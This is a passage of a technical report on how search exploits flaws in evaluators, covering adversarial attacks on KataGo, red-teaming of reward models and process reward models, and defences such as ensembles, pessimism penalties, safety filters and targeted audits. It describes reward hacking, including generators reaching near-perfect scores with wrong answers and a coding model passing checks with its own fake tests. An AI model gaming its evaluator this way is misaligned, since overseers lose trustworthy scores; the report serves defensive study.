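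The policy may also contribute deeper in the tree. The search has to explore the opponent's capturing moves to detect the danger to the ring, and it will rarely do so if the policy assigns them low probability. A direct test would combine the policy output of a flawed network with the value output of a repaired one, and vice versa, but the KataGo studies did not include this test.

The policy and value outputs may depend on the same faulty internal calculation. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a position with a ring and a nearly identical one where a single stone broke the ring. Clear differences first appeared in a few channels about two thirds of the way through the network, before it splits into the two outputs. Later training against the flaw changed the same channels in a similar way. In a network like this, replacing only the value output might not remove the error.

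Other superhuman programs shared KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server.

### Three defences and how they failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the new networks. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against one of these networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

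Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly, to play at about the level of top human players. They chose it because KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which KataGo's developer had suggested might make long chains of stones hard to judge.

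The table shows how new or retrained adversaries performed against each defence. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 network, different flaw | 512 | 91% | 6% |
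| Known positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary in the second row found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from taking a stone back.

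In the nine-round experiment, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary over 95% of the time at 256 visits. The next adversary then found another version of the ring, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences, but KataGo's defense against one version did not reliably work against the next.

The nine rounds did help somewhat, and the defence worked much better with a larger search. The new adversary in the fifth row won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, and the defended program became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original network when both used 4,096 visits.

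The vision transformer's result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots. They also cite a 2024 study in which a network combining convolution with a transformer was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

### Compute as a measure of robustness

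An adversary's win rate alone does not measure how hard a flaw was to find. Tseng and colleagues therefore define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more search per move than the program does. An audit can only put an upper limit on this number, because a better training method might find the same flaw with less compute.

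They also define inference-compute robustness as how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. The natural baseline is how quickly the same program's results improve against an ordinary opponent. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the program has an error that search propagates.

Expressing the adversary's compute as a share of the program's has two drawbacks. First, the program's compute is often an estimate. Wang and colleagues reported that the original ring adversary took 14% of KataGo's training compute, but Tseng and colleagues, who estimated a higher total for KataGo, reported 10%. Second, the share looks large when the target is small or briefly trained. The 467% for the vision transformer includes all the work on the original adversary. Retraining that adversary to beat the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, less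 than the 563 spent training the transformer. An audit of a small evaluator should therefore also report absolute compute.

### What Go can show about other systems

KataGo's adversary chooses every second move, whereas a best-of-*n* system has no opponent, only its own generator and search. If the generator only samples answers, it gets no feedback from the evaluator, so any answer that exploits the evaluator's errors arises by chance. Training the generator on the evaluator's scores gives it that feedback, much as the Go adversary had. The Go results are therefore a closer guide to using an evaluator for training than to using it only to choose among samples.

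The win rates are also a poor guide to how the evaluator performs in ordinary use. An adversary that wins 97% of its games can reliably bring about a ring position, but such positions are rare in normal play.

The Go results show that a program can play very well on average and still make elementary mistakes, and that it can learn to beat every known adversary and still lose to the next. Go's few legal moves and exact result for every game favoured defence, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that open-ended tasks will probably be harder to defend. But Go programs might also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the case for searching against language-model evaluators should rest mainly on tests of those evaluators.

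### Searching for failures in language-model evaluators

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a generator to find answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. They used it on three leading reward models of the time. A search counted as successful if the reward model preferred its answer to an ordinary one but a reference judge preferred the ordinary one.

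| Reward model | Example of a highly scored fault | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | repeating the question | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | gibberish inside a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | no punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The last three columns give the success rate according to three reference judges. In the second row, an auditor who relied on Llama 405B would have missed most of the failures that people confirmed. People judged only about 50 pairs per method, so their rates are uncertain by several points, but the gap between their rate and Llama 405B's in that row is far larger.

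Training a generator on the reward model's score for longer than was useful produced failures in only 18% to 24% of cases, according to the same source. Adding a second reward model made the search much more effective because it directed the generator towards answers on which the two models disagreed. However, this search cannot find an answer that both models overrate. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a second reward model built on a different base model.

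Different searches can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same evaluator. Two groups tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) edited correct solutions to school mathematics problems to make the final answer wrong, then looked for edits that raised the score anyway. Padding solutions with steps that merely claimed to verify the result produced 44 such failures when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, but only one when it was the lowest step score.

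The difference follows from simple arithmetic. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r*, and an editor adds *m* steps with an average score of *u*, the overall average changes by:

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(u - r)$$

Four filler steps scoring 0.98 raise a four-step solution with an average of 0.60 to 0.79. Extra steps can never raise the minimum.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise evaluators' scores for faulty solutions. They used the score of the lowest-rated step for the Qwen evaluator, and the score of the last step for evaluators from the Skywork family, which estimate the chance of success at each step. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork evaluator, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The search failed on the Qwen evaluator, where the average fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

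Those tests missed a weakness in the Qwen evaluator that appeared when the researchers trained generators on the evaluators' scores alone, using problems from a difficult high-school competition. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. With the Qwen evaluator, the generator learned to write very short solutions that avoided errors by containing almost no mathematics. With Skywork, it learned to write elaborate but faulty ones. The low accuracy is not surprising, since the generator had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were hard. The important result is that near-perfect scores did not indicate correct answers.

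### Training an evaluator on the failures

Developers can label the failures from an audit as bad answers and add them to the evaluator's training data. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 examples, retrained the reward model and searched again. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded.

A generator trained on the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so anyone comparing the two reward models on that benchmark would have missed most of the improvement.

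They trained a new adversary in each round, which makes their result stronger than a win against one fixed adversary, but every round used the same search method. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether protection against one method carries over to another. They took answers that people had rejected and used beam search to edit them until a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored them above the preferred answer. Each search scored 256 versions per step, for up to 512 steps.

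The table compares a standard reward model with one trained on several kinds of attack at once. It gives the share of searches that succeeded and the average number of steps, counting unsuccessful searches as 512 steps.

| Type of edit | Standard training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters and words | 93.3%, 98 steps | 62.7%, 276 steps |
| Changes guided by the evaluator's gradients | 95.3%, 94 steps | 64.7%, 272 steps |
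| Changes suggested by a language model | 99.3%, 49 steps | 97.0%, 83 steps |

The training made the first two searches much harder but hardly reduced the success of the third. Training only on gradient-guided changes similarly cut that search's success rate to 68.3% but left the third's at 97.0%. An auditor who tests a repaired evaluator only with the method used to repair it will overestimate how robust it is.

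No reference judge checked the edited answers, so these success rates, including the 97.0% figure, may count cases in which the higher score was partly deserved. A language model suggests readable changes, some of which may improve a bad answer. One published example started as harmful instructions and ended with a statement that such content is not allowed.

The steps show differences that success rates alone can hide. In a related test on a document retrieval model, adversarial training looked much more effective under a search with one sixteenth of the budget than under the full search, because the smaller search stopped before it reached the remaining failures.

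The combined training lowered the reward model's average benchmark score only slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9. Language models trained using 8-billion-parameter reward models with this training were also slightly better. They won about 46% of comparisons, while language models trained using the standard version won 39% to 43%, and the rest were ties. Larger reward models were not always more robust. Among three public ones with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model generally resisted edits best.

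*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an attacker and a detector together. The attacker, a text generator, earns reward for high evaluator scores and loses reward when the detector recognises an exploit or when its text drifts too far from normal language. This resembles the alternating defence in Go, so a detector that catches the attacker it trained with still needs to be tested against a new attacker.

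### A procedure for language-model evaluators

Testing the evaluator on known tricks is a sensible first check. *HARVE* (2026) provides 1,203 pairs of good and manipulated answers covering 13 patterns. All eight reward models it tested failed severely on some of the patterns. An evaluator that fails such a test needs repair before anyone spends compute on a search.

1. **Define a failure in advance.** The auditor chooses a reference judge and decides how large a drop in target quality counts. A higher score alone is not a failure, because the search may have found a better answer.
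2. **Search with at least two generators.** One should be the system's own, and the other should come from a different model family, because an error that one generator rarely reaches may be easy for another to find. The auditor runs the system's normal search at its usual budget and well above it, then trains a generator on the evaluator's scores. The Qwen case shows why the last step is needed.
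3. **Track several features at once.** These might include length, stated confidence, formatting, repetition and agreement with the user. The auditor divides the answers into groups by these features and keeps the worst failure in each group, so that one easy exploit does not fill the whole report.
4. **Have the reference judge score the winners.** The judge should see them mixed with ordinary answers and without their scores. People should check a sample, particularly when the judge is a language model.
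5. **Report the compute spent before each failure appeared.** Useful figures are the number of candidates scored, the GPU-hours and the share of searches that had found a failure by each budget.
6. **Repair the evaluator and search again from the start.** At least one search method should play no part in the repair, so that it can serve as a fresh test.

The grouping in step 3 comes from Shihab and Afrin, who also show how it can mislead. In a simulated landscape of 576 groups, they repaired every group the search had reached, which was 96% of them, but the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. Coverage therefore limits how many failures can remain, but not how severe the worst one is.

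To bound the worst failure, an auditor would need to know how quickly severity can change between similar answers. Suppose it changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and every possible answer lies within distance *r* of a tested one. If no tested answer has severity above ε, then no answer has severity above ε + *Lr*. Nobody has a reliable way to measure those distances for ordinary text, so the bound mainly shows how much a complete guarantee would require.

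Their experiment also suggests what step 6 can realistically achieve. After they retrained the Qwen evaluator on the failures they had found, a fresh search succeeded in 3.7% to 7.4% of cases, down from 14.8%, and the largest score gain fell from 0.33 to about 0.2. The improvement came from training on failures in general, and keeping a diverse collection of them added no measurable benefit to the repair. A diverse collection still helps show an overseer what kinds of failure exist.

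For step 5, suppose an auditor runs 1,000 searches on different questions. The auditor might report that 2% had found a confirmed failure after 1,000 candidates, 9% after 10,000 and 30% after 100,000. These invented figures show that failures are still appearing at the largest budget. A single success rate of 30% would hide that, and an average number of search steps would depend on how the auditor counted the unsuccessful searches.

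If 300 searches on independently chosen questions all find nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that the same search would succeed on fewer than 1% of similar questions, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of search or to larger search budgets.

The overseer can then compare the number of candidates the audit scored with the number the deployed system will score. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day with best-of-100 scores a million candidates daily. Those candidates are independent samples, so they are less likely to reach a given flaw than the same number of directed edits. But if the audit scored only 50,000 candidates, the service will exceed that number in its first two hours.

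## Reducing what the search can exploit

Adversarial training removes some of the errors that an audit finds, but a new search will usually find others. Developers can limit the harm from those by changing how the system uses the scores. Some changes weaken the selection and need no extra computation. Others add a small network, more evaluators or a stronger check.

### Choosing the number of candidates

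A smaller *n* gives the evaluator's rarest errors fewer chances to win, and it also saves computation. Khalaf and colleagues designed an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the best *n* from a set of answers that have both evaluator scores and trusted labels. It converts each score into a position *u* in the score order, from 0 to 1, and looks for the *n* at which the expected quality of the winner stops rising:

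$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

Here $q(u)$ is again the average quality at position $u$. The condition holds at the $n$ for which quality and $\ln u$ are uncorrelated among the winners. Winners from higher positions are better on average when $n$ is smaller than this and worse when it is larger.

In an invented example, an answer is good only if its score falls between the 50th and 99th percentiles, so the top 1% of scores all belong to bad answers. The highest-scoring of $n$ candidates is then good with probability $0.99^n - 0.5^n$. That is 49% for one candidate, 92.6% for six, 85.1% for 16 and 36.6% for 100. HedgeTune would choose six.

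The choice depends heavily on the labels for the highest-scoring answers. If people label 200 answers at random, there is a 13% chance that none comes from the top 1%. It is better to label a larger share of the high-scoring answers and give each of them less weight in the calculation.

Khalaf and colleagues did not test how few labels are enough. Their main experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, all labeled by a larger reward model. They note that simply trying several settings also finds a good one. This is safer if quality might change direction more than once as the setting increases, because HedgeTune's condition can hold at a minor peak or even at a low point.

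### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-*n* draws the same candidates but picks one at random, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen. Candidate *i*, with score $s_i$, has probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta s_j}}$$

Aminian and colleagues, who credit the method to Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, show that this rule maximises the average score plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With β = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. For four candidates at positions 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, β = 5 gives probabilities of about 58%, 37%, 5% and 1%, while β = 50 gives the first candidate 99%.

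When the scores are positions between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues prove a limit on how strongly the rule can select:

$$\text{KL} \leq \log\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

The amount of selection never exceeds β, however large *n* becomes. With β = 2, even a million candidates cannot produce more selection than about best-of-19. This limit holds only if the formula uses the candidates' ranks instead of their raw scores. With raw scores, a candidate with an enormous faulty score gets nearly all the probability.

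Aminian and colleagues tested the rule on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with a 1-billion-parameter generator and a language model as the reference judge. When they used a weak reward model to choose the answers, harmlessness declined at large *n*. Softening reduced the decline, although the differences were only a few hundredths on a normalised scale. With a strong reward model, there was little decline for softening to reduce. This is consistent with their theory, in which ordinary best-of-*n* has the better guarantee when the evaluator makes no errors.

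Khalaf and colleagues found larger gains in an artificial test that reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best β gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-*n*. Finding that β required the same trusted labels as finding *n*. When higher scores went with lower quality throughout, the best setting was β = 0, which ignores the evaluator.

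### Marking down unusual answers

Both methods above treat all high scores alike. Pessimism instead trusts a score less when the evaluator is less likely to be right about that answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why this matters through coverage, which describes how often the generator already gives the answers the search should find. For a generator π and an ideal system π\*, the coverage coefficient is

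$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

A high coefficient *C* means poor coverage. For example, *C* is 100 if the ideal system returns only the best 1% of the generator's answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator produces them.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the evaluator's average squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every selection method, there are cases where quality falls short of the ideal by at least

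$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With *C* = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more computation cannot remove it. An evaluator with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 can be exact on 99% of answers and off by 0.5 on the remaining 1%, which may be the answers the search selects.

The InferenceTimePessimism method penalises the system for returning answers much more often than the generator would. It uses rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on its score. Beyond a set point, adding candidates no longer raises the evaluator's score. On school mathematics problems, best-of-*n* accuracy rose and then fell for several generators, while accuracy under this method did not fall.

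The method restrains all rare answers equally, including rare good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, note that it seldom beats best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*. They propose a penalty for each individual answer instead:

1. The generator writes ordinary answers to a set of training questions. Nobody has to label them.
2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce one layer of the reward model's internal activations on those answers.
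3. During the search, the predictor's squared error on a candidate measures how unfamiliar that candidate is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the score and returns the answer with the highest result.

The test of the penalty used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and up to 512 candidates, with a predictor that was trained only on school mathematics. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, *n*, followed by the accuracy at *n* = 512.

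| Selection by | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the combined score's best result was 3.3 points above the reward model's best and 11.1 points above the reward model's result at 512 candidates. The paper reports these gains as relative increases of 4.2% and 15.5%. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model at all. The combined score's result on BigBench-Hard still fell 7.5 points between its peak and 512 candidates, so the penalty reduced overoptimization there but did not stop it.

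Part of the gain may come from formatting. The generator had to end each answer in a particular way, and in the paper's example the penalty favoured an answer that did so over a wordy one that did not. Accuracies of 8% to 14% on competition mathematics are also low, given that Li and Zhu's 8-billion-parameter Llama system reached 57% on such problems. Many answers may have failed because of their format rather than errors in the mathematics.

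Because the penalty compares activations inside the reward model, it also misses overrated answers whose activations are ordinary. For example, an answer overrated for its slightly more assertive wording could go unpenalized. On hard questions, the right answer may itself be unusual and so be penalized.

The versions of the predictor that reproduced the activations most closely led to lower accuracy, apparently because they also did so for unusual answers, which therefore received little penalty.

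### How much a group of evaluators adds

Averaging several evaluators reduces the errors that they do not share. Suppose *J* evaluators have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances, so the average error has variance

$$\frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

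Independent evaluators would give $\sigma^2/J$. The group is therefore worth this many independent evaluators:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

When the correlation between evaluators' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five evaluators is equivalent to averaging 5/3, or 1.67, independent ones, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to averaging 100/50.5, or 1.98. The equivalent number can never exceed $1/\rho = 2$, because averaging does not remove the error that all the evaluators share.

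The effect on a search is modest. In the earlier example with equal spreads of quality and error, one evaluator choosing among 16 candidates gave an expected quality of 1.25. Five evaluators with ρ = 0.5 raise it to 1.40, and a hundred raise it to 1.44.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and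 2.5 points. Even with access to the correct labels, established ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

The figure may be somewhat high for ordinary tasks. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, and if people split almost evenly on an item and all nine models choose the less popular reading, that counts as nine shared errors. But a test on pairs of chatbot answers gave an effective number of 2.0, so ambiguous sentences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. All these tests used fixed items and involved no search.

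### What disagreement cannot reveal

Some systems mark down an answer when its evaluators disagree about it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this approach. Write evaluator *j*'s score as $Q + E_j$. For any quantity *h* that varies between answers,

$$Q + E_j = (Q + h) + (E_j - h)$$

Raising true quality by *h* and lowering every evaluator's error by *h* leaves every score the same. If five evaluators all give a padded answer 0.9, its true quality may be 0.9 with no error, or 0.4 with a shared error of 0.5. The evaluators agree perfectly in both cases, and no calculation on their scores can distinguish the two.

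The paper also limits the quality that a search loses by choosing the highest average score instead of the best of its *K* candidates:

$$\text{expected loss} \leq 2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Here *v* is the variance of the average error, and the errors must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With σ = 1, five evaluators and ρ = 0.5, *v* is 0.6, and the limit for 100 candidates is 4.7. This limit is too loose to guarantee anything, since the best of 100 candidates is only about 2.5 above average when quality has a spread of 1. It is more useful for showing how *v* must change as the search grows. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles log *K*, so *v* would have to fall to 0.3 to keep the limit the same. Adding evaluators can't achieve this when ρ = 0.5, because *v* never falls below 0.5.

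In a real search, Afrin and Shihab had five evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of the five scores gave a right answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than single evaluators achieved on average. A perfect judge would have chosen a right answer about 37% of the time. No other way of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or penalising disagreement, clearly beat the plain average. The generator rarely produced right answers, so the results may not apply to stronger systems.

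### Measuring shared errors with two reference judges

Estimating common-mode error requires a judge outside the group, but that judge makes mistakes too. If it wrongly marks an answer down, all the evaluators appear to have overrated that answer. Its random errors are therefore counted as common-mode error and inflate the estimate.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two reference judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators'. Let $\bar{S}$ be the group's average score and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the two judges' scores, with each question's average removed. Then:

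$$E\left[(\bar{S} - R_1)(\bar{S} - R_2)\right] = \text{Var}(\bar{E})$$

The judges' errors are independent, so they average out of the product. In simulations with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of that value no matter how noisy the judges were.

If both judges share the evaluators' errors, the differences shrink and the estimate can fall to zero, which is falsely reassuring. An answer key and a human reader make a better pair than two language models. On open-ended questions, the rank correlation between two learned judges from different families was −0.21, so they could not both be sound references.

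The method also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used it with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems to calculate a guaranteed limit on the search's losses. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with an estimated variance of 0.017, so the limit was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimated that a useful limit would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

### Combining weak evaluators into a small one

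Saad-Falcon and colleagues show how much a larger group can achieve when its members get different weights. Their system, Weaver, converts the scores of up to 33 reward models and model judges into accept-or-reject votes and discards the least reliable voters. It then combines the rest:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \prod_i \frac{P(\text{vote}_i \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{vote}_i \mid \text{wrong})}$$

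Weaver estimates each voter's accuracy from how often pairs of voters agree. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often answers are right overall. The table gives accuracy when a 70-billion-parameter model generates 100 answers per question.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
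| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Averaging ten leading reward models gave worse results than taking the first answer on two benchmarks. Weighting matters when evaluators differ widely in accuracy, which may explain why it helped here and not in the other experiments. The paper also fits separate weights to questions of different difficulty, but it measures difficulty by the share of right answers, which a deployed system would not have.

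The formula assumes that the votes are independent given whether an answer is right. Suppose each voter accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right. An answer that all five voters accept is 99.9% likely to be right if their votes are independent in this way, but only 80% likely if the voters are effectively copies of one model. Copies also agree with each other often, and this agreement can be counted as evidence of accuracy, so a large family of similar models can outvote better ones.

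Running all these evaluators takes far more computation than generating the answers, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced them with the 396-million-parameter evaluator described earlier. The paper gives two figures for how much of Weaver's performance this evaluator kept, 98.2% and 98.7%. It also reports a 99.97% saving in computation, but its totals fall from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, a saving of 97%. These two savings figures are consistent if the totals include generating the answers and the 99.97% covers only scoring them.

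Training the small model on Weaver's verdicts teaches it the voters' shared errors as if they were correct labels. Combining the votes before training partly cancels errors that only one voter makes, but not the shared ones, and the small model adds mistakes of its own. It also replaces many votes with one number, so overseers lose the disagreement that could have revealed some of the errors.

Developers can recover part of that information by running the full group on a sample of winning answers. Differences between the group's scores and the small model's will expose the small model's own mistakes, but finding the mistakes they share still requires an outside judge. The 98% figure comes from held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't measure how well the small model would perform in a larger search or against a generator trained on its scores.

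### Adding a safety filter

Many systems first remove answers that a safety model rejects and then return the remaining answer that the evaluator scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this selection step can undo the filtering. The safety model wrongly accepts a few unsafe answers, and if the evaluator tends to overrate them, a larger search returns them more often.

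In the simulation, 39% of candidates are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The evaluator's errors are five times as large on the unsafe group. The filter's error rate stays the same as the search grows, but the share of returned answers that are unsafe rises from about 2% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

They then gave 714 harmful prompts to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, which wrote up to 256 answers to each. Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety model, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier judged which were unsafe. When the Beaver reward model chose among the answers that passed the filter, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When a Skywork reward model chose among the same answers, the share fell to 6.8%.

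The unsafe results fall into two cases. In 1.6% of searches with 256 candidates, every answer the filter accepted was unsafe, so the reward model could not have helped. In the other case, an unsafe answer outscored a safe one, which happened in 11.7% of searches with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. An overseer should therefore measure a filter's failures among the winners at the deployed *n*, because tests on ordinary answers miss the effect of the evaluator.

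Pessimism can limit the amplification. Wachi and colleagues adapted the approach of Huang and colleagues by giving each accepted answer a weight of

$$\max\left(0, \frac{r - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where *r* is its score, cut off at a fixed maximum, β sets the caution and λ makes the weights average 1. If κ is the unsafe share of accepted answers before ranking, and *C* is the coverage coefficient measured against those answers, the unsafe share afterwards is at most

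$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

With κ = 2.5% and *C* = 2, the guarantee allows up to 18% of answers to be unsafe, so it is weak unless the ranking barely changes the probabilities. The cautious method also cannot bring this share to zero, because the filter has already let unsafe answers in. It can also be less safe than ordinary best-of-*n*. With the Skywork reward model, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-*n*, because it relied less on a reward model that ranked safe answers higher.

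### Where to spend expensive checks

A full test suite or careful human review is often too expensive to use on every answer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of these checks during training, when errors change the generator itself. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter model writes programs and can pass the basic check by supplying its own fake tests, while the full check runs the real tests.

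The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of *K* answers of which *k* pass the cheap check, each passing answer is reinforced with strength

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

With *K* = 16 answers per group, a passing answer's group-normalized advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if twelve pass. An answer that passes by cheating therefore gains most when few others pass. Li and colleagues check the groups with the fewest passes first. If they catch an answer cheating, they set its reward as far below the reward for failing as the reward for passing is above it.

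About 24% of the answers were cheats when training began. After 40 steps without resource-intensive checks, the share had risen to around 53%. Checking a third of the passing answers, in randomly chosen groups, left it at 36% to 52%. Starting instead with the groups that had the fewest passing answers brought it close to zero in all three runs. This also took about half as many checks, because fewer answers passed once cheating declined.

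The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. When answers caught cheating received only the ordinary reward for failure, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46%. With a larger penalty, the same rule cut cheating to 0.04%. Checking 20% of passing answers was enough to suppress cheating, but checking 10% left it at 40% to 45%.

The experiments assume that the expensive check is reliable. If it has a blind spot, the training will push the generator towards it.

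This rule does not directly apply to a search that leaves the generator unchanged. In such a search, a rejected cheat has no effect on later answers and only the winner reaches the user, so the checks should go to winners. If the check rejects a winner, the system could try the runner-up, but it should not keep trying until something passes, because repeated attempts would select answers that fool the check as well as the evaluator.

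### A plan for the example system

The hypothetical system introduced at the start of this report has an 8-billion-parameter generator and a 400-million-parameter evaluator, and it generates 100 answers per question. Suppose it handles 10,000 questions a day. The results below are invented.

1. **Set *n*.** People label the winners at *n* = 1, 4, 16, 32 and 100 for 400 questions, which takes at most 2,000 judgments. On half of the questions, 62%, 70%, 75%, 75% and 69% of the winners are right. The developer chooses 16, since 32 does no better and takes twice the computation. On the other half, 16 gives 73%, and that is the figure to report.
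2. **Try softer selection.** The saved answers and scores can be reused, so this needs only labels for the new winners. If it does no better at *n* = 16, the developer leaves it out.
3. **Add the penalty for unfamiliar answers.** The developer trains the predictor on the generator's own answers, then tests it on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Hard questions need a separate check, because the penalty may remove rare right answers.
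4. **Add a second evaluator with a different base model.** People label several answers to each of a few hundred questions, and the developer calculates how strongly the two evaluators' errors correlate within a question. At ρ = 0.5, averaging the two cuts the error spread by 13%. At 0.9 it cuts it by less than 3%, and the second evaluator is hardly worth running.
5. **Test the safety filter on winners.** If the unsafe share is higher at *n* = 16 than at *n* = 1, the developer tries another evaluator or a smaller *n* before relying on a stricter filter.
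6. **Repeat the first step with new questions.** Every change to the score changes which answers win, so the best *n* may have moved. The developer also compares length, stated confidence and flattery before and after, in case the pressure has shifted to another bias.

A 70-billion-parameter judge from a third model family then checks 500 answers a day. If computation grows with parameters, as assumed earlier, the plan needs less than a fifth of the original system's computation. In the table, 1 is the computation needed to generate one answer.

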